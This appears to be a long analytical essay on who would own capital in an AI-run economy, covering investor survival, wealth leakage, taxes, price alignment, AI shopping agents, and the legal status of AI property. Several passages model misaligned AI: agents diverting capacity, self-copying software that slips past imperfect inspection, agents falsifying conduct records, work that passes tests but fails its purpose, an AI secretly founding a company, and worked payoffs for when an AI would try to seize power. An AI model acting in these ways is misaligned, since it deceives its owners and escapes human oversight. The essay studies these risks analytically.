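Here β is the investor's discount factor, which is higher for more patient people. The true probability of each event is p, and the probability the investor assigns to it is q. The sum measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. Any investor whose index is below the highest one eventually loses everything.

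Suppose that each year one of two chip designs turns out to be better, and that the first wins 60% of the time. Ann knows this and reinvests 95% of her wealth each year. Ben thinks the odds are even but reinvests 98%. Ben loses 0.020 a year in the index from his mistake but gains 0.031 from his lower impatience, so he eventually holds all the wealth even though Ann understands the market better. Among investors who save equally, the best forecaster wins. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) reaches a similar result for investors that follow different learning rules, which makes it relevant to machines. One investor's share goes to 1 if its portfolio alone comes closest to the true probabilities.

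If Trammell and Patel are right that everyone with the same budget will get equally good AI advice, human and machine owners won't differ in forecasting for long. They could still differ in how much they save and how much risk they take. On risk, Trammell and Patel point to the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake on each bet so that wealth grows fastest in the long run. For a yearly bet at even odds that wins 60% of the time, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth, which then grows by about 2% a year over the long run. If someone stakes half instead, their wealth shrinks by about 3% a year, because the wins don't make up for the losses. If everyone saves the same fraction and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule eventually own almost everything.

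Real economies break several of the conditions. Markets are incomplete, so over-optimistic investors can push prices so high that sensible investors spend instead of saving, and their wealth dwindles. People also die. In the model in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new investors keep replacing old ones, and the richest at any moment are those whose bold bets happened to succeed. The better forecasters die before their accuracy can make them rich. Machines and perpetual trusts would not die, so the theorem might describe them better than it describes people.

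A machine economy would depart further from another condition of the survival index, however, which is that total output stays within fixed bounds. When output grows fast, survival also depends on γ. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that the less risk-averse investor survives in a growing economy. Blume and Easley explain that this has little to do with risk, since it would also happen in an economy without any. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, especially if additional spending quickly loses its value to them. At a 20% return, an owner's wealth grows by only 8.5% a year if ρ is 3% and γ is 2, half as fast as that of an equally patient owner with γ at 1. Owners with ordinary human wants would therefore be at a disadvantage if they competed with machines whose goals can absorb any amount of resources.

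But the rule assumes that owners mean to spend everything one day, and many very rich people run out of things to buy. In the two-owner example, people who kept their spending at its first-year level and reinvested the rest would permanently hold 98% of all capital. If their spending rose tenfold before levelling off, they would keep about 86%, and if it rose a hundredfold, about 43%. Forecasting that people will lose their share therefore means forecasting that they will keep finding much more to consume.

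### Share and welfare

When holdings become equal in the example, people own and spend about 150 times as much as they did at the start, and nobody has taken anything from them. Beren, the AI researcher whose comparison with the aristocracy appeared earlier, expects much the same combination of growing wealth and a shrinking share. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses his comparison to illustrate a future that its author would welcome, in which people and AIs share power peacefully and both gain.

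A falling share harms people only where they compete with machine owners for something whose supply can't grow, such as land. If land stays a constant fraction of all wealth, its price rises 842,000-fold by year 100 in the example, while human wealth rises 13,800-fold. A given fraction of human wealth would then buy about a sixtieth as much land as before. This would matter to tenants but not to people who already own their homes and farms. Political influence is also limited, since growth can't give everyone more say over the same government.

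### How much leaks

Thrift alone would not preserve human owners' share if wealth passed to newcomers, as it did from landlords to mill owners. Beren points out that if incumbents lose even 1% of their share in each round of investment, it shrinks geometrically. After 69 rounds it has halved, since 0.99^69 is about 0.5.

The arithmetic is right, but how much it matters depends on whether newcomers take a share of all wealth or only of new wealth. If they took 1% of all wealth every year, the incumbents' share would halve in 69 years. It is more natural to assume that they take 1% of the new wealth, since the incumbents already own the old. The table shows how long it would take the incumbents' share to fall from all to half of an economy that grows by 20% a year, if everyone reinvests and no wealth returns to the incumbents.

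| Part of incumbents' new wealth that newcomers keep | Years until incumbents hold half | Times the economy has doubled by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 416 | 109 |
| 10% | 41 | 11 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 |

A 1% leak hardly matters, because no economy could double 109 times before running out of matter and energy. Beren's argument depends instead on his guess, given without figures, that incumbents today probably keep less than half of the value from growth. If he is right and machines are the newcomers, people lose their share much faster than in the two-owner example. Their wealth grows by 10% a year in both cases, but here the other half of their income goes to a competitor instead of being consumed.

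Some of the wealth would also flow back. AI firms would pay rent for land and power, some would go bankrupt owing money to people, and governments would tax them. If incumbents lose 1% of their share each round but recover 3% of newcomers' share, their share settles at 75%. Beren's geometric decline happens only if almost no wealth flows back.

Leakage doesn't always create a new owner. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), households own all AI capacity, but the AI agents divert part of it away from useful work. People lose output, but no rival owner accumulates wealth. The agents divert more when AI is plentiful. After an accident destroys a fifth of the capacity, useful AI services become scarce, so the agents have a stronger reason to work productively. The chance of another such accident drops from 4.88% to 2.97%, then rises again as people rebuild. If real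 machines behaved this way, leakage would be worst in the abundant economy that Trammell and Patel describe.

### Whether the newcomers can be owned

Trammell and Patel accept that founders and early employees have until now kept much of the gain from fast-growing new firms, so the biggest new fortunes haven't all gone to people who were already the richest. They call this wealth churn, and they expect it to end when entrepreneurs are themselves capital that somebody owns and can pass on.

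Suppose investors put $10 million into a company for half of its shares, and the company grows to be worth $1 billion. If the founder is a person, she gets $500 million. If the founder is an AI system that belongs to the investors, they get all $1 billion. If the AI system can keep its half, churn continues and the $500 million goes to a machine.

Christiano had anticipated the argument about leakage. He wrote that if other people's windfalls reduce an owner's returns, then being in a position to receive windfalls is valuable, and in a machine economy that position is another kind of capital to buy. Someone with 1% of all resources would also own 1% of the newcomers who receive windfalls. This answers Beren only if every newcomer has an owner.

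The dispute is therefore mainly about who holds the founding shares of companies that AI systems start. Trammell and Patel have to assume that a person or a human institution holds them from the start, and that owners can tell when an AI founder is withholding something. Beren has to assume a population of independent AI systems that trade and save for themselves. On present evidence Trammell and Patel have the stronger case, since companies build AI systems for their own profit, but their argument doesn't cover systems that end up without an owner anyway. Whether the law would let such a system own property is a separate question.

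Owned firms can also stop serving their owners' purposes because of which firms survive. Blume and Easley report Dutta and Radner's result that firms that maximize dividends, giving more weight to early ones, almost certainly fail in the end, while firms that follow some other rules have a chance of lasting for ever. After a long time, nearly all surviving firms may be ones that did not maximize dividends in this way. The shareholders of the failed firms still did well, because they had already taken their money out. This selection favours firms that keep their cash, and it affects the human share only if shareholders can't eventually make those firms pay it out.

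### Taxes and required spending

A tax can preserve the human share, depending on its rate and who pays it. In the two-owner example, a 25% tax on everyone's returns only delays the point of equality from year 53 to year 68 if people spend the revenue. A tax that took half of the machine owners' returns and nothing from people would slow the growth of the machine owners' capital to 10% a year and hold their share at 1%, even if people spent all of the revenue.

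*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a basic income funded by a capital tax can reduce income inequality as much as giving everyone capital would, provided the basic income rises with total capital income. A tax on AI services, such as a charge per token of text, would help for a while but eventually have a negligible effect, because in the paper's model these services earn a shrinking share of total income.

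Trammell and Patel also suggest making the richest owners spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must already spend 5%. They consider 5% close to meaningless when capital earns many times that. At a return of 100%, it would delay equality in the example by only about a year and a half. At a return of 20%, it would delay equality from year 53 to about year 103. It would be difficult to decide what counts as spending, since an owner could meet the requirement by paying for research that makes it richer.

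### What data would decide

The most useful figures would come from new companies. For each cohort of AI firms, statisticians could record what share of the value after five or ten years belongs to investors who were already rich, to human founders and staff, and to entities that no person can direct or draw money from. If the last share stayed near zero while AI systems took over founding and running companies, Trammell and Patel would be right about churn. If it kept growing after taxes, rents and bankruptcies, Beren's arithmetic would begin to apply.

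Evidence on spending would matter as much. Tax records could show whether very rich families spend a smaller part of their income when returns rise, and whether their heirs do the same. If families that earned 20% a year still reinvested only half of it, people would lose their share to any machine owner that reinvested everything, even if the law carefully protected their property.

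## Do prices and competition direct machine investment toward what people want?

Owning capital does people little good unless the capital makes things they want. Consumers influence car factories by buying cars, but almost none of them buy blast furnaces or chip-making equipment. In a machine economy, machines would sell most goods to other machines, so consumers' wishes could affect those sales only through prices.

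### Prices for things people never buy

The best formal argument that prices would direct machine investment toward what people want comes from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. In 1939 he developed linear programming, a method for finding the most valuable use of limited resources. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) applies his work to an economy in which people neither make anything nor manage production. Consumers' spending sets the prices of the goods they buy. All other goods are used up in production, so their prices must be set in another way.

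Suppose the economy gets 100 units of steel a year, a car sells for 10 and takes two units, and nothing else is scarce. One more unit of steel would allow half a car more, so steel is worth 5, which economists call its shadow price. Now suppose a washing machine sells for 4 and takes one unit. With steel at 5, its maker would lose 1 on each, so firms make only cars. The washing-machine firm can decide this without knowing anything about cars. A planner would choose the same thing, because 50 cars are worth 500 and 100 washing machines only 400.

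The same reasoning applies to investment. If a mining robot could add 20 units of steel a year, steelmakers would pay up to 100 a year for its services at these prices.

Kantorovich's theorem covers any number of goods and processes. A production plan is optimal, in the sense that no small change would increase the value of what people consume at current prices, exactly when shadow prices exist such that

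value of outputs − value of inputs = 0 for every process in use, and ≤ 0 for every idle one.

Car-making passes this test, since 10 − 2 × 5 = 0, but washing-machine production stays idle because it would lose money (4 − 5 = −1). Competing firms that seek profit would therefore settle on a plan that a planner would also accept. Although car-making only breaks even, the steel's owners receive 500. McAllester compares purchases to votes and describes an economy that responds to them as aligned with human values.

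The theorem describes a resting point but not how an economy would reach it. McAllester notes that a plan at that point might not be the best one overall, that planners would have to keep measuring prices as output changed, and that the adjustment process could have its own weaknesses. Within those limits, the result supports Scott Alexander's argument that companies selling to other companies can still serve people, as long as human purchases set the prices at the end of the supply chain.

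### Whose purchases count

Rich people have more influence over what gets produced because they can spend more. If a car costs 10, a collector can buy a fifth one while a nurse who can pay only 9 gets none. McAllester sets fairness aside but observes that prices would better reflect what people value if everyone had the same basic income. If Trammell and Patel are right about who will own capital, prices might accurately direct machines toward what a few families want.

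The theorem also assumes that only people buy things for their own sake. Suppose a machine owner bids 7 for steel because it wants to expand its own computers. The steel in a car now costs 14, the car sells for 10, and car-making stops. No firm has made a mistake or broken a rule. (The price of cars would rise as they became scarce, so people who could pay 14 or more might still get one.)

Whether people lose overall depends on who owns the steel. If people own it, they collect 700 instead of 500 and may be better off, provided they can spend the money on other things they want. People who wanted a car and own no steel lose. If the machine owner already controls the steel, people get neither the cars nor the payment.

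If machines are buyers, prices could direct investment toward what they want rather than what people want. Economists would not necessarily call this a market failure. The first welfare theorem holds that competitive markets, under certain conditions, reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that the theorem depends on whose gains and losses count. That used to be obvious, but with machines as buyers, the same use of steel can be efficient if they count and wasteful if they don't.

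*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) reaches a bleaker result. In every equilibrium of its model, agents much more powerful than people bring people no economic benefit, because people don't adopt what the agents offer. That seems too strong as a forecast, since someone with ore to sell can gain from a far more capable buyer, as the steel owners do above.

### When machines do the shopping

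Even if only people had money, they might let AI agents spend it. Developers can't specify everything a person wants, just as lawyers can't write a contract that covers every eventuality. Hadfield and Koh conclude that nobody can be sure what trained agents are optimizing, even if the agents optimize well, and therefore doubt that the welfare theorems carry over.

An AI shopper might buy its owner the wrong things at given prices. More seriously, many such mistakes could change the prices. Suppose AI shoppers will pay 6 for a washing machine that people value at only 4. The price of steel rises to 6, the steel for a car now costs 12, and all the steel goes into washing machines. The mistake about washing machines has stopped car production, and people get goods they value at 400 instead of 500.

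Hadfield and Koh explain that prices stay accurate if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If a million agents each misjudge a product by about $1 at random, the average error is about a tenth of a cent. But if they all run the same model and it overrates the product by $1, the average error is $1.

Agents on sale in 2025 did not meet this condition. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose among eight products on a mock shopping site. Their estimates imply that an agent was 1.4 to 3.4 times as likely, depending on the model, to pick a product when it was in the top row as when it was directly below. The models were biased toward different columns, so those errors would partly cancel if people used a mixture of models, but the bias toward the top row was shared and would not cancel. Newer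 models may well choose better, but their remaining errors will still be correlated as long as a few companies supply most of the agents.

Agents' mistakes don't always hurt buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which distorted choices lower prices so much that consumers gain on balance. Perrier also derives a limit on how much an agent's mistakes can hurt one person at given prices. If the agent misjudges the worth of each affordable purchase by at most $5, its owner loses at most $10 compared with the best choice. For example, an agent that underrates a purchase worth $100 by $5 and overrates one worth $91 by $5 will choose the second, and its owner loses $9.

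This limit is useful only if people's wants are their own. A company whose AI changes what its customers want could fully satisfy the new wants and still leave the customers worse off by their earlier standards. Perrier's version of the welfare theorem therefore requires that someone compensate people for such influence or regulate it. It also requires that agents' mistakes carry a price and that buyers can verify quality. The old proof holds under these conditions, so the main difficulty is meeting them.

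Sellers' agents could distort prices too. In experiments that Hadfield and Koh review, independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and there is similar evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms stop experimenting with lower prices too early. If steelmakers' algorithms settled on a price of 7, car-making would stop just as it did when the machine owner bid 7, although nobody wanted the steel for anything else. A company that sells pricing agents might profit from this, since firms would pay more for agents that keep prices high together.

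Rules that work on human sellers may not work on machines. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets like car repair, where the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. Making the work verifiable consistently improved efficiency among human subjects but not among AI agents. AI sellers committed fraud almost always or almost never, depending on their objective. Competition would then help buyers only if it favoured sellers whose objectives don't lead them to commit fraud.

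### Software that favours its own kind

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues informally that competition will favour selfish AI systems. *The Selfish Machine* argues that buyers can choose docile systems, as Caplan argued about ems, except when AI systems reproduce without human supervision. But buyers can do this only if they can tell which systems are docile, and a software buyer may have much less evidence than a dog breeder, who can see which puppies bite.

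Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model a market in which buyers can't fully see what they are buying. Each machine consists of hardware and software. It first makes h copies of itself, software included, and turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. The supply of electricity is fixed, and firms decide how much each machine gets, so people can always unplug one. An efficient machine has h = 1, so if it makes three units in its lifetime, one replaces it and two are goods for people. A copying error could produce a few machines with h slightly above 1.

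If buyers can read the software, prices can stop the error from spreading. Nobody pays for copies of the self-promoting machine, so its owner can't recover the cost of the electricity it would need to multiply, and cuts its power. If buyers can't see the software at all, they pay the same for every machine. The faulty type then gets as much electricity as the others, makes more copies and spreads.

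Most real cases lie between these two. Buyers might see how many copies a machine's producer made, but with a random error. Suppose the error is never more than 0.1, so that a normal machine can show any reading from 0.9 to 1.1. Even if people scrap every machine with a higher reading, the faulty type multiplies in each generation by

h × the chance of a reading no higher than 1.1

The table shows this for two kinds of measurement error. In one, the chance of an error falls steadily with its size, reaching zero at the limit of 0.1. In the other, all errors up to the limit are equally likely.

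| Copies per machine | Pass inspection, large errors rare | Growth per generation | Pass inspection, all errors equally likely | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 99.5% | +0.5% | 95% | −4% |
| 1.05 | 87.5% | −8% | 75% | −21% |

When large errors are rare, inspection catches very greedy machines but misses slightly greedy ones. If the distortion is small enough, a machine always gains more from extra copies than it loses to inspection. Ely and Szentes prove this for any imperfect signal, however accurate. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines, and people consume nothing. The machines have multiplied until each gets just enough electricity to replace itself, and machines and electricity are both priced at zero.

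The right-hand side of the table shows that the proof depends on the shape of the error. Ely and Szentes assume a continuous distribution, which rules out the abrupt cut-off in the equally likely case. Their assumption is more natural, since real measurement errors usually become rarer as they get larger. But a test with a sharp threshold could protect a market that a vaguer test of similar accuracy could not.

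A greater weakness of the model is that buyers look at only one reading from one parent. If they kept records of each machine's ancestry, they could average the readings of its whole family. With 400 machines descended from the same faulty one, the typical error in the average falls to about 0.002, so an excess of 0.01 is easy to detect. A distortion a tenth as large would take about 40,000 machines to detect, though it would also spread much more slowly. Hadfield and Koh propose registering AI agents and keeping records of their conduct, but warn that agents might erase or falsify those records.

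A blog post on an earlier draft, Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), suggests other changes to the model. Rising costs would slow machines that only copy themselves, and people could use better contracts instead of just destroying the faulty machines they detect. A simpler defence would be to stop machines from installing their own software and have people load every new machine from a checked master copy, so that errors would not pass from one generation to the next. But Ely and Szentes point out that AI already helps to train AI, so some inheritance may be hard to avoid.

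The model shows that profit-seeking buyers are not enough to keep investment directed toward what people want when small distortions reproduce. It doesn't estimate how quickly the distortions would spread or whether people would notice their consumption falling in the meantime, so it is better evidence of this weakness in markets than of where they will end up.

### Work that nobody checks

Agents could also drain output without copying themselves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes work that passes its tests but doesn't do what it was meant to do. For example, an agent might write code that works until someone exploits a hidden flaw, or run an investment fund that earns steady returns by taking a risk that eventually ruins it. Such work uses real resources and counts toward GDP, and the failure appears only later.

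They write the drain, or leak, as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − v)L

where L is the amount of work agents do, v is the share people can verify, and τ is the agents' alignment on a scale from 0 to 1. They subtract the leak in the ordinary accumulation equation:

change in capital = Y − C − X − δK

where C is human consumption. They call this a predator–prey relation because the leak competes with both consumption and reinvestment. The figures below are illustrative, and each unit of leaked work uses up one unit of output.

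| | Early | Later, stable | Later, runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Agent work | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Share verified | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| Alignment τ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Leak | 2 | 3 | 35 |
| Human consumption | 70 | 105 | 105 |
| Wear | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Change in capital | +13 | +22 | −10 |

In the runaway column, output is 50% higher than at the start, but the capital stock is shrinking. Agent work has only doubled, but the leak has grown more than seventeenfold because verification and alignment also got worse. People could keep capital from shrinking only by consuming less.

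Catalini and colleagues expect both to get worse unless people act. Checking is expensive when results take years to appear or when few people have the experience to judge them, and automation removes the junior jobs in which people get that experience. Alignment in their model also needs continual upkeep. With constant effort it settles at

τ = T / (T + D)

where T is the human effort spent on oversight and D is the pressure to drift, which grows as agents do more that people can't check. If D is 0.4, raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 raises alignment from 0.2 to about 0.56. Using AI to check AI is cheaper, but similar systems tend to miss the same errors, so the measured share of verified work can rise while alignment falls.

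The comparison with predators is loose. Predators starve when they run out of prey, but the leak equation doesn't reduce agent work when capital shrinks. In reality, agents need data centres, so a fall in capital would presumably cut the leak. Nobody has measured the parameters, so the model can't predict which regime an economy will enter.

Catalini and colleagues mention Zillow's home-buying business, which collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model overvalued houses. Unchecked software can waste a lot of money, as this case shows, but a firm eventually bears the losses from its own mistakes. Competition does much less to correct mistakes when the losses fall on others. They therefore recommend strict liability, which would give firms a reason to pay for more checking. They also suggest capping agent work according to how much of it people can verify. Keeping the leak below 5 would limit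 an economy to about 167 units of agent work in the stable column, but only about 14 in the runaway column.

The paper also considers people who regard AI systems as humanity's successors and would count the leak as the successors' consumption. That view doesn't fit the paper's own examples. A hidden software flaw benefits neither humans nor machines, whereas a machine owner that buys steel for its own purposes at least gets what it wanted.

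### Evidence that would decide between them

Statisticians could test whether human purchases still set prices by using input–output tables to trace steel, electricity and chips to their final buyers. Investment would be harder to classify, because a new factory might serve future consumers or just supply companies that sell only to each other. Records of who receives the income would help to distinguish the two. If a growing share of electricity went for many years to entities that sold nothing to people and paid them nothing, we could no longer conclude from Kantorovich's theorem that the economy served human wants.

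Mistakes by AI shoppers are easier to study. Researchers could have people make a randomly chosen share of their purchases themselves, then compare these with what their agents would have bought. Most importantly, this would show whether agents from different companies err in the same direction.

Researchers could test the claim about self-promoting software in a simulated market. They would release slightly greedy variants, give buyers readings of different quality, and see whether the prices buyers pay eliminate the variants. They could then add ancestry records or a checked master copy and measure how much each helps.

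To estimate the leak, companies could recheck a random sample of accepted agent work after one, three and ten years. The fraction that had failed its purpose would directly estimate (1 − τ)(1 − v). If that fraction fell as agents took on longer tasks, the stable regime would look likely. If it rose while the same work kept passing its initial tests, growth in output would be a poor measure of how well the economy was serving people.

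## Can machines own property, and would human property survive them?

In the earlier example with two owners, a machine owner that reinvests everything overtakes people within two generations, but only if it can keep what it earns, and current law gives it no right to do so. People have that right, and the forecast that they will live off machine capital assumes courts and police will keep upholding it.

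### Who can hold title

Title is a legally enforceable right to a thing, and only a legal person can hold it. Human beings are legal persons from birth, and a company becomes one when it registers. A legal person can open a bank account, sign contracts and answer for its debts. An AI system can do none of this in its own name. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that whatever an agent does ultimately depends on a person who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys.

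Suppose a developer's AI agent earns $5,000 by keeping the books for small shops, and the money goes into an account in the developer's name. The developer owns the money, even if the agent decides how to spend all of it. If the developer goes bankrupt, the creditors can take the money, and the agent has no standing to object.

Several American states have put this into law. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and North Dakota and Utah followed. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that all three laws stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Utah's also binds the courts, according to Fox News. The bill tracker FastDemocracy shows that in April 2026 Tennessee changed the meaning of "person" in its state code to exclude AI, software, computer hardware and any other machine.

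Pending bills in Ohio and Missouri would bar AI systems from owning property. The Ohio bill would also bar them from bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business, according to its official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). It went to a House committee in October 2025, and FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* records no vote on it. The Missouri bill, which a Senate committee heard in March 2026, would also keep AI from serving as a company's manager or director, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a bill against AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 the same month, but Legilist's *HB 3546* lists no action after April 21.

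The sponsors worry mainly about blame. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), the Oklahoma sponsor says that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that a company whose self-driving car crashes must not be able to blame the software. In Washington, after voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights, a legislator responded with a bill listing things that could never have them, including AI, weather and atmospheric gases.

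Machines couldn't own property before these laws, so the main effect is to stop judges and officials from changing that later. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of the laws and bills has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. It suggests requiring legislators to renew them after ten years. The Nonhuman Rights Project also challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026. Even a permanent ban on machines holding legal title would not settle who controls an asset in practice.

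### Companies without people, wallets without names

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern found a way for software to run a company that nobody owns. A person forms a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's output, and then resigns as its only member. The company is still a legal person, so it can own a bank account or a warehouse, and the program controls how it uses them.

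It is unclear how long such a company could last. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that the uniform act, a model for state laws, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. An operating agreement may be able to override this rule, because the act lists the grounds for dissolution that an agreement can't change, such as fraud, and having no members is not on the list. New York's statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets. Even so, Fagan thinks existing law probably prohibits companies without people. An ordinary corporation would be even harder to run without people, since Delaware, like other states, requires every director to be a natural person.

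Laws like Utah's may not close this loophole, because the legal person in Bayern's scheme is the company, not the AI. The Ohio and Missouri bills come closer, since they would bar AI from leading a business. A court would still have to decide whether a program counts as a manager if the agreement only requires the company to follow the program's instructions.

Cryptocurrency lets software control money without a company. A wallet consists of a public key, which works like an account number, and a private key, which signs payments. A program can generate both instantly, and the network doesn't check whether the user is a person. Bayern observed that banks could work the same way if they paid out to anyone who proved they knew a passcode.

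Xu proposes an economy built on this, in which agents would earn cryptocurrency, bid for computing time and negotiate with power producers, until they could maintain themselves without human intermediaries. One agent could hire another through a smart contract, a program that holds the fee and releases it on proof that the work is done. Groups of agents could pool their money in a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose rules and treasury are programs on a blockchain.

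Xu describes such agents as owning assets, but a wallet gives them only control, not legal title. If a thief copies the agent's private key and empties the wallet, the agent can't sue. A court can rule that the coins belong to the agent's developer, but nobody can move them without the key.

Control through a wallet is also physically vulnerable, because the program runs on somebody's computer and whoever has that computer can copy the key or switch the machine off. Secure chips can hide the key even from the computer's owner, but the owner can still switch the machine off. An agent's control would be hard to end only if it had copies of itself with several suppliers, all willing to serve a customer they couldn't identify.

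### Wealth that nobody owns

Suppose a program collects news stories, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments. If the record of who owns it disappears, the program keeps running and collecting payments. In Fagan's view the immediate problem is tax, because a business whose profits go untaxed can undercut one that pays. It can also grow faster. With a 20% return and a 25% tax, taxed capital grows by 15% a year and untaxed capital by 20%. The economist Tyler Cowen raised a related case, in which AI agents create more agents without being told to. He suggested that nobody would own these.

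Fagan replies that old rules of property law can assign an owner to nearly all of them. One rule, accession, gives the owner of a thing whatever is closely connected to it, so the owner of a cow owns her calf and the owner of a deposit owns the interest. In Fagan's example, a company tells its AI to "generate profit". The AI secretly sets up a second company and sells medical software based on discoveries it has kept to itself. Under accession, the first company owns the second.

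The analogy alone doesn't settle the matter, because an AI may not depend on its maker as a calf depends on its mother. David Hume listed separateness and independence among the reasons for treating one part of a thing as the more important, which would favour the machine. Fagan settles the question by looking at incentives, and argues that a company that couldn't keep what its AI produced would spend less on making the AI capable.

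Accession works only if someone can trace the AI to its maker. The maker might lose track of it, or hide the connection to avoid tax and liability. If an untraceable AI sits on a firm's private servers, Fagan would give it to the firm. If it runs on rented cloud servers, he would give it to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody, just as a hunter comes to own a wild elk by catching it. If catching an AI would cost more than it is worth, governments or charities could pay a bounty.

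These rules suit an abandoned newsletter well, but they have two drawbacks. A reward for capturing ownerless AI also encourages people to steal someone else's and claim it was untraceable. Fagan also assumes that the risk of accidentally losing an AI doesn't deter people from building one, because they don't expect accidents. But if an AI is worth 100 and costs 91 to build, a builder who expects a 10% chance of losing it values it at only 90 and won't build it. Firms would presumably learn to expect such losses after seeing a few.

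The rule of first capture is harder to apply to capable systems. It makes whoever first captures an AI its rightful owner, but someone still has to capture it. If an AI can protect its keys from every attacker, it remains ownerless regardless of the law.

Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, would act before anything gets lost. Every AI agent or robot above a certain size would carry a digital record naming its legal owner, who would pay tax on the machine's earnings. The machine would have no rights or duties. This would help with careless owners, but not with people who hide an AI on purpose, because they wouldn't register it. Syed and colleagues have designed the scheme but not yet tested it.

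### A stake in keeping the peace

Governments could instead let machines own property. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that this would make people safer. If an AI's goals differ from people's and they can switch it off whenever they like, it has little to lose by trying to escape or seize power. People who realise this have a reason to switch it off first, so each side may attack even though both would do better by trading. An AI that could own property and enforce contracts would have something to lose by attacking.

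As a rough example, suppose that seizing power would be worth 100 to an AI and that it would lose everything it has if it tried and failed. If it has nothing, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If it has property worth 20, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 20%. Property also gives courts something to take away, since a fine has no effect on a system that owns nothing.

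The main objection is that an AI's wealth might grow until nobody could take it back. The property that gives an AI a reason to keep the peace also buys computing power, security and political influence. Suppose seizing power would gain it 100, and its wealth grows from 20 to 50 while its chance of success rises from 10% to 60%. At first it would risk 20 for an expected gain of 10, so it keeps the peace. Later it would risk 50 for an expected gain of 60, so it attacks. Ownership would then have only delayed the attack and made it more likely to succeed. If the chance had risen to just 40%, peace would have held. The dispute depends on whether wealth adds to a machine's power faster than it adds to its stake, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

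If AIs cannot own property, a government can order a developer to shut an AI down and hand over the money the AI controls. If they can, the law that protects a pensioner's savings also protects an AI's, and AIs can lawfully increase their share of all capital from 1% to half. People could reserve the right to cancel an AI's ownership at will, but the AI would then have little reason to rely on it.

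A limit fixed in advance looks like the best compromise. The AI could count on keeping its wealth up to a cap, or whatever remained after a tax like the one that held the machine share at 1% in the two-owner example. But a smaller stake would give the AI less reason to keep the peace, and somebody would still have to enforce the limit. Fagan adds that an AI with legal title could still hide wealth by creating untraceable copies that collect payments and secretly pass them back.

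The new state laws rule out even a small trial of this idea, apparently by accident. Their sponsors talk about consciousness and liability, but the argument from peace depends on neither. It applies even to a system that feels nothing, as long as it responds to incentives.

### What a deed depends on

Humans could lose their property rights even if machines never gain any. Kulveit points out that a property right is often just an entry in a database kept by a state or a company. The entry protects the owner because the state has a monopoly on force, can identify violators, and is willing to enforce the rules neutrally. Where colonial and communist governments lacked that willingness, owners lost their private property.

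A woman owns her flat because a land registry lists her name and the police would remove a squatter. If machines kept the registry and did the policing, her title would last only as long as those machines, or whoever directed them, upheld it.

She could lose the flat without anyone breaking the law. It could hold several hundred racks of servers, and a government that served machines could tax it based on its value for that use. She might pay the tax out of her shares, which would rise with the economy, but perhaps not fast enough. In the two-owner example, the price of land rises about 60 times as much as human wealth over a century. If her other wealth followed the human average, a land tax that took 0.1% of that wealth each year at the start would take about 6% a year by the end.

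### An AI that only calculates

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks how an AI far stronger than any government would treat people if it cared nothing for them. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and can either buy it from the people who own it or take it. He concludes that the AI would usually stop short of taking everything.

He begins with a weaker AI that governments can still punish. If a theft costs people 8 and punishing it costs them 4, they will punish it, so the AI buys its zinc. If punishing it costs 12, they won't punish it, so the AI steals the zinc.

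He then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and that people can move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. Suppose taking everything brings the local AI 10 in the first year but only 2 a year afterwards, because people have left. Taking part brings 6 every year. If the AI values each year's gain at 90% of the previous year's, the first plan is worth 28 and the second 60, so it takes only part. In general, it holds back if

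δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is the gain from taking everything in the first year, s the gain in each later year, T the yearly gain from taking part, and δ the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. With these numbers, it holds back if δ is at least 0.5. People are still worse off than if the AI paid for its zinc, and the protection disappears if the rivals cooperate with each other.

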